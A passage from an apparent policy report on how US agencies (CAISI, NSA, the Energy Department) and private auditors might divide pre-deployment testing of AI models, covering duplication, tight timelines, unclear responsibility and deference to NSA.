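| Judging the result | CAISI | NSA's director | Energy Department | Auditor, then the commerce secretary if the danger is imminent |
| Deciding who learns it | CAISI's director, with the developer's consent for its information | Government agencies | Developer receives a report | Developer publishes a redacted audit |
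| Acting on it | Developer | Developer | Energy Department can penalise a developer that refuses to take part | Commerce secretary can suspend the model |
| Likeliest failure | Too little money, and advice that officials ignore | Assessor defers to NSA | Department favours its research partners | Auditor favours its customer |

### When agencies repeat, delay or contradict one another

A developer could end up submitting the same model to CAISI, NSA, UK AISI and a private auditor. Some repetition is useful, because a second tester may catch the first one's mistakes. But each extra copy gives thieves another target, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Agencies could avoid some of this risk by sharing one secure copy of the model and judging the results separately.

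Coordination also takes time, and the testers have little of it. The 1989 agreement between NIST and NSA gave them 60 days to settle a dispute before either could appeal. The June order gives the government only 30 days with a model. If CAISI, a research centre and NSA tested it one after another, each would have about ten days, and a delay by one would leave less time for the next.

Dividing the work can also leave nobody clearly responsible for a mistake. In August 2026, senators wrote to the administration to ask who was responsible for these decisions, and their letter named seven bodies that might have a role, from NSA to the White House science office (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Even specialists describe the roles differently. IAPS includes NIST among the agencies that NSA and its partners must consult on the classified benchmark, while the Congressional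 Research Service lists NIST only as having a role in designing the voluntary framework.

Deference is harder to prevent because it can happen while everyone follows the rules. NIST's leaders deferred to NSA even though the 1989 agreement gave both agencies the same formal rights. A civilian tester today could reduce this risk by recording its verdict before seeing NSA's. If the two disagreed, the official making the final decision would have to explain the choice in writing. Congress could then see how often the civilian tester had changed its verdict and how often the official had overruled it, even if the models' names and scores stayed secret.
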